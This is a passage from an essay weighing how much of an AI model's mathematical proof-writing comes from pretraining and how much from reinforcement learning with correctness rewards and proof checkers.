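The proofs also should not be credited to next-token prediction alone. In its announcement, OpenAI attributes them to an "internal frontier model" without describing how it was trained. If OpenAI followed pretraining with reinforcement learning on mathematics, as developers now routinely do, part of the training rewarded the model for being right rather than for matching text.

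Critics who point out that the loss formula has no term for truth are talking about pretraining. A reward for correct answers does favor truth, at least where someone can check it. It favors sound steps less directly, since a bad argument sometimes reaches the right answer. But if a system had to produce complete proofs for a checker, the checker would reject a bad argument even when its conclusion was right.

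Prediction would still deserve some of the credit. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen what a model already does at least occasionally, so a network that had never learned to write mathematics would almost never earn a reward. Pretraining supplies the concepts, the techniques and some idea of which technique suits which problem. On this account, any analogies would come mostly from pretraining, and later training would teach the model which ones to rely on.

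That is plausible, but no one has shown that it happened. Researchers could test it by giving a base model and its further-trained successor the same problems, checker and amount of computation, then comparing their proofs.
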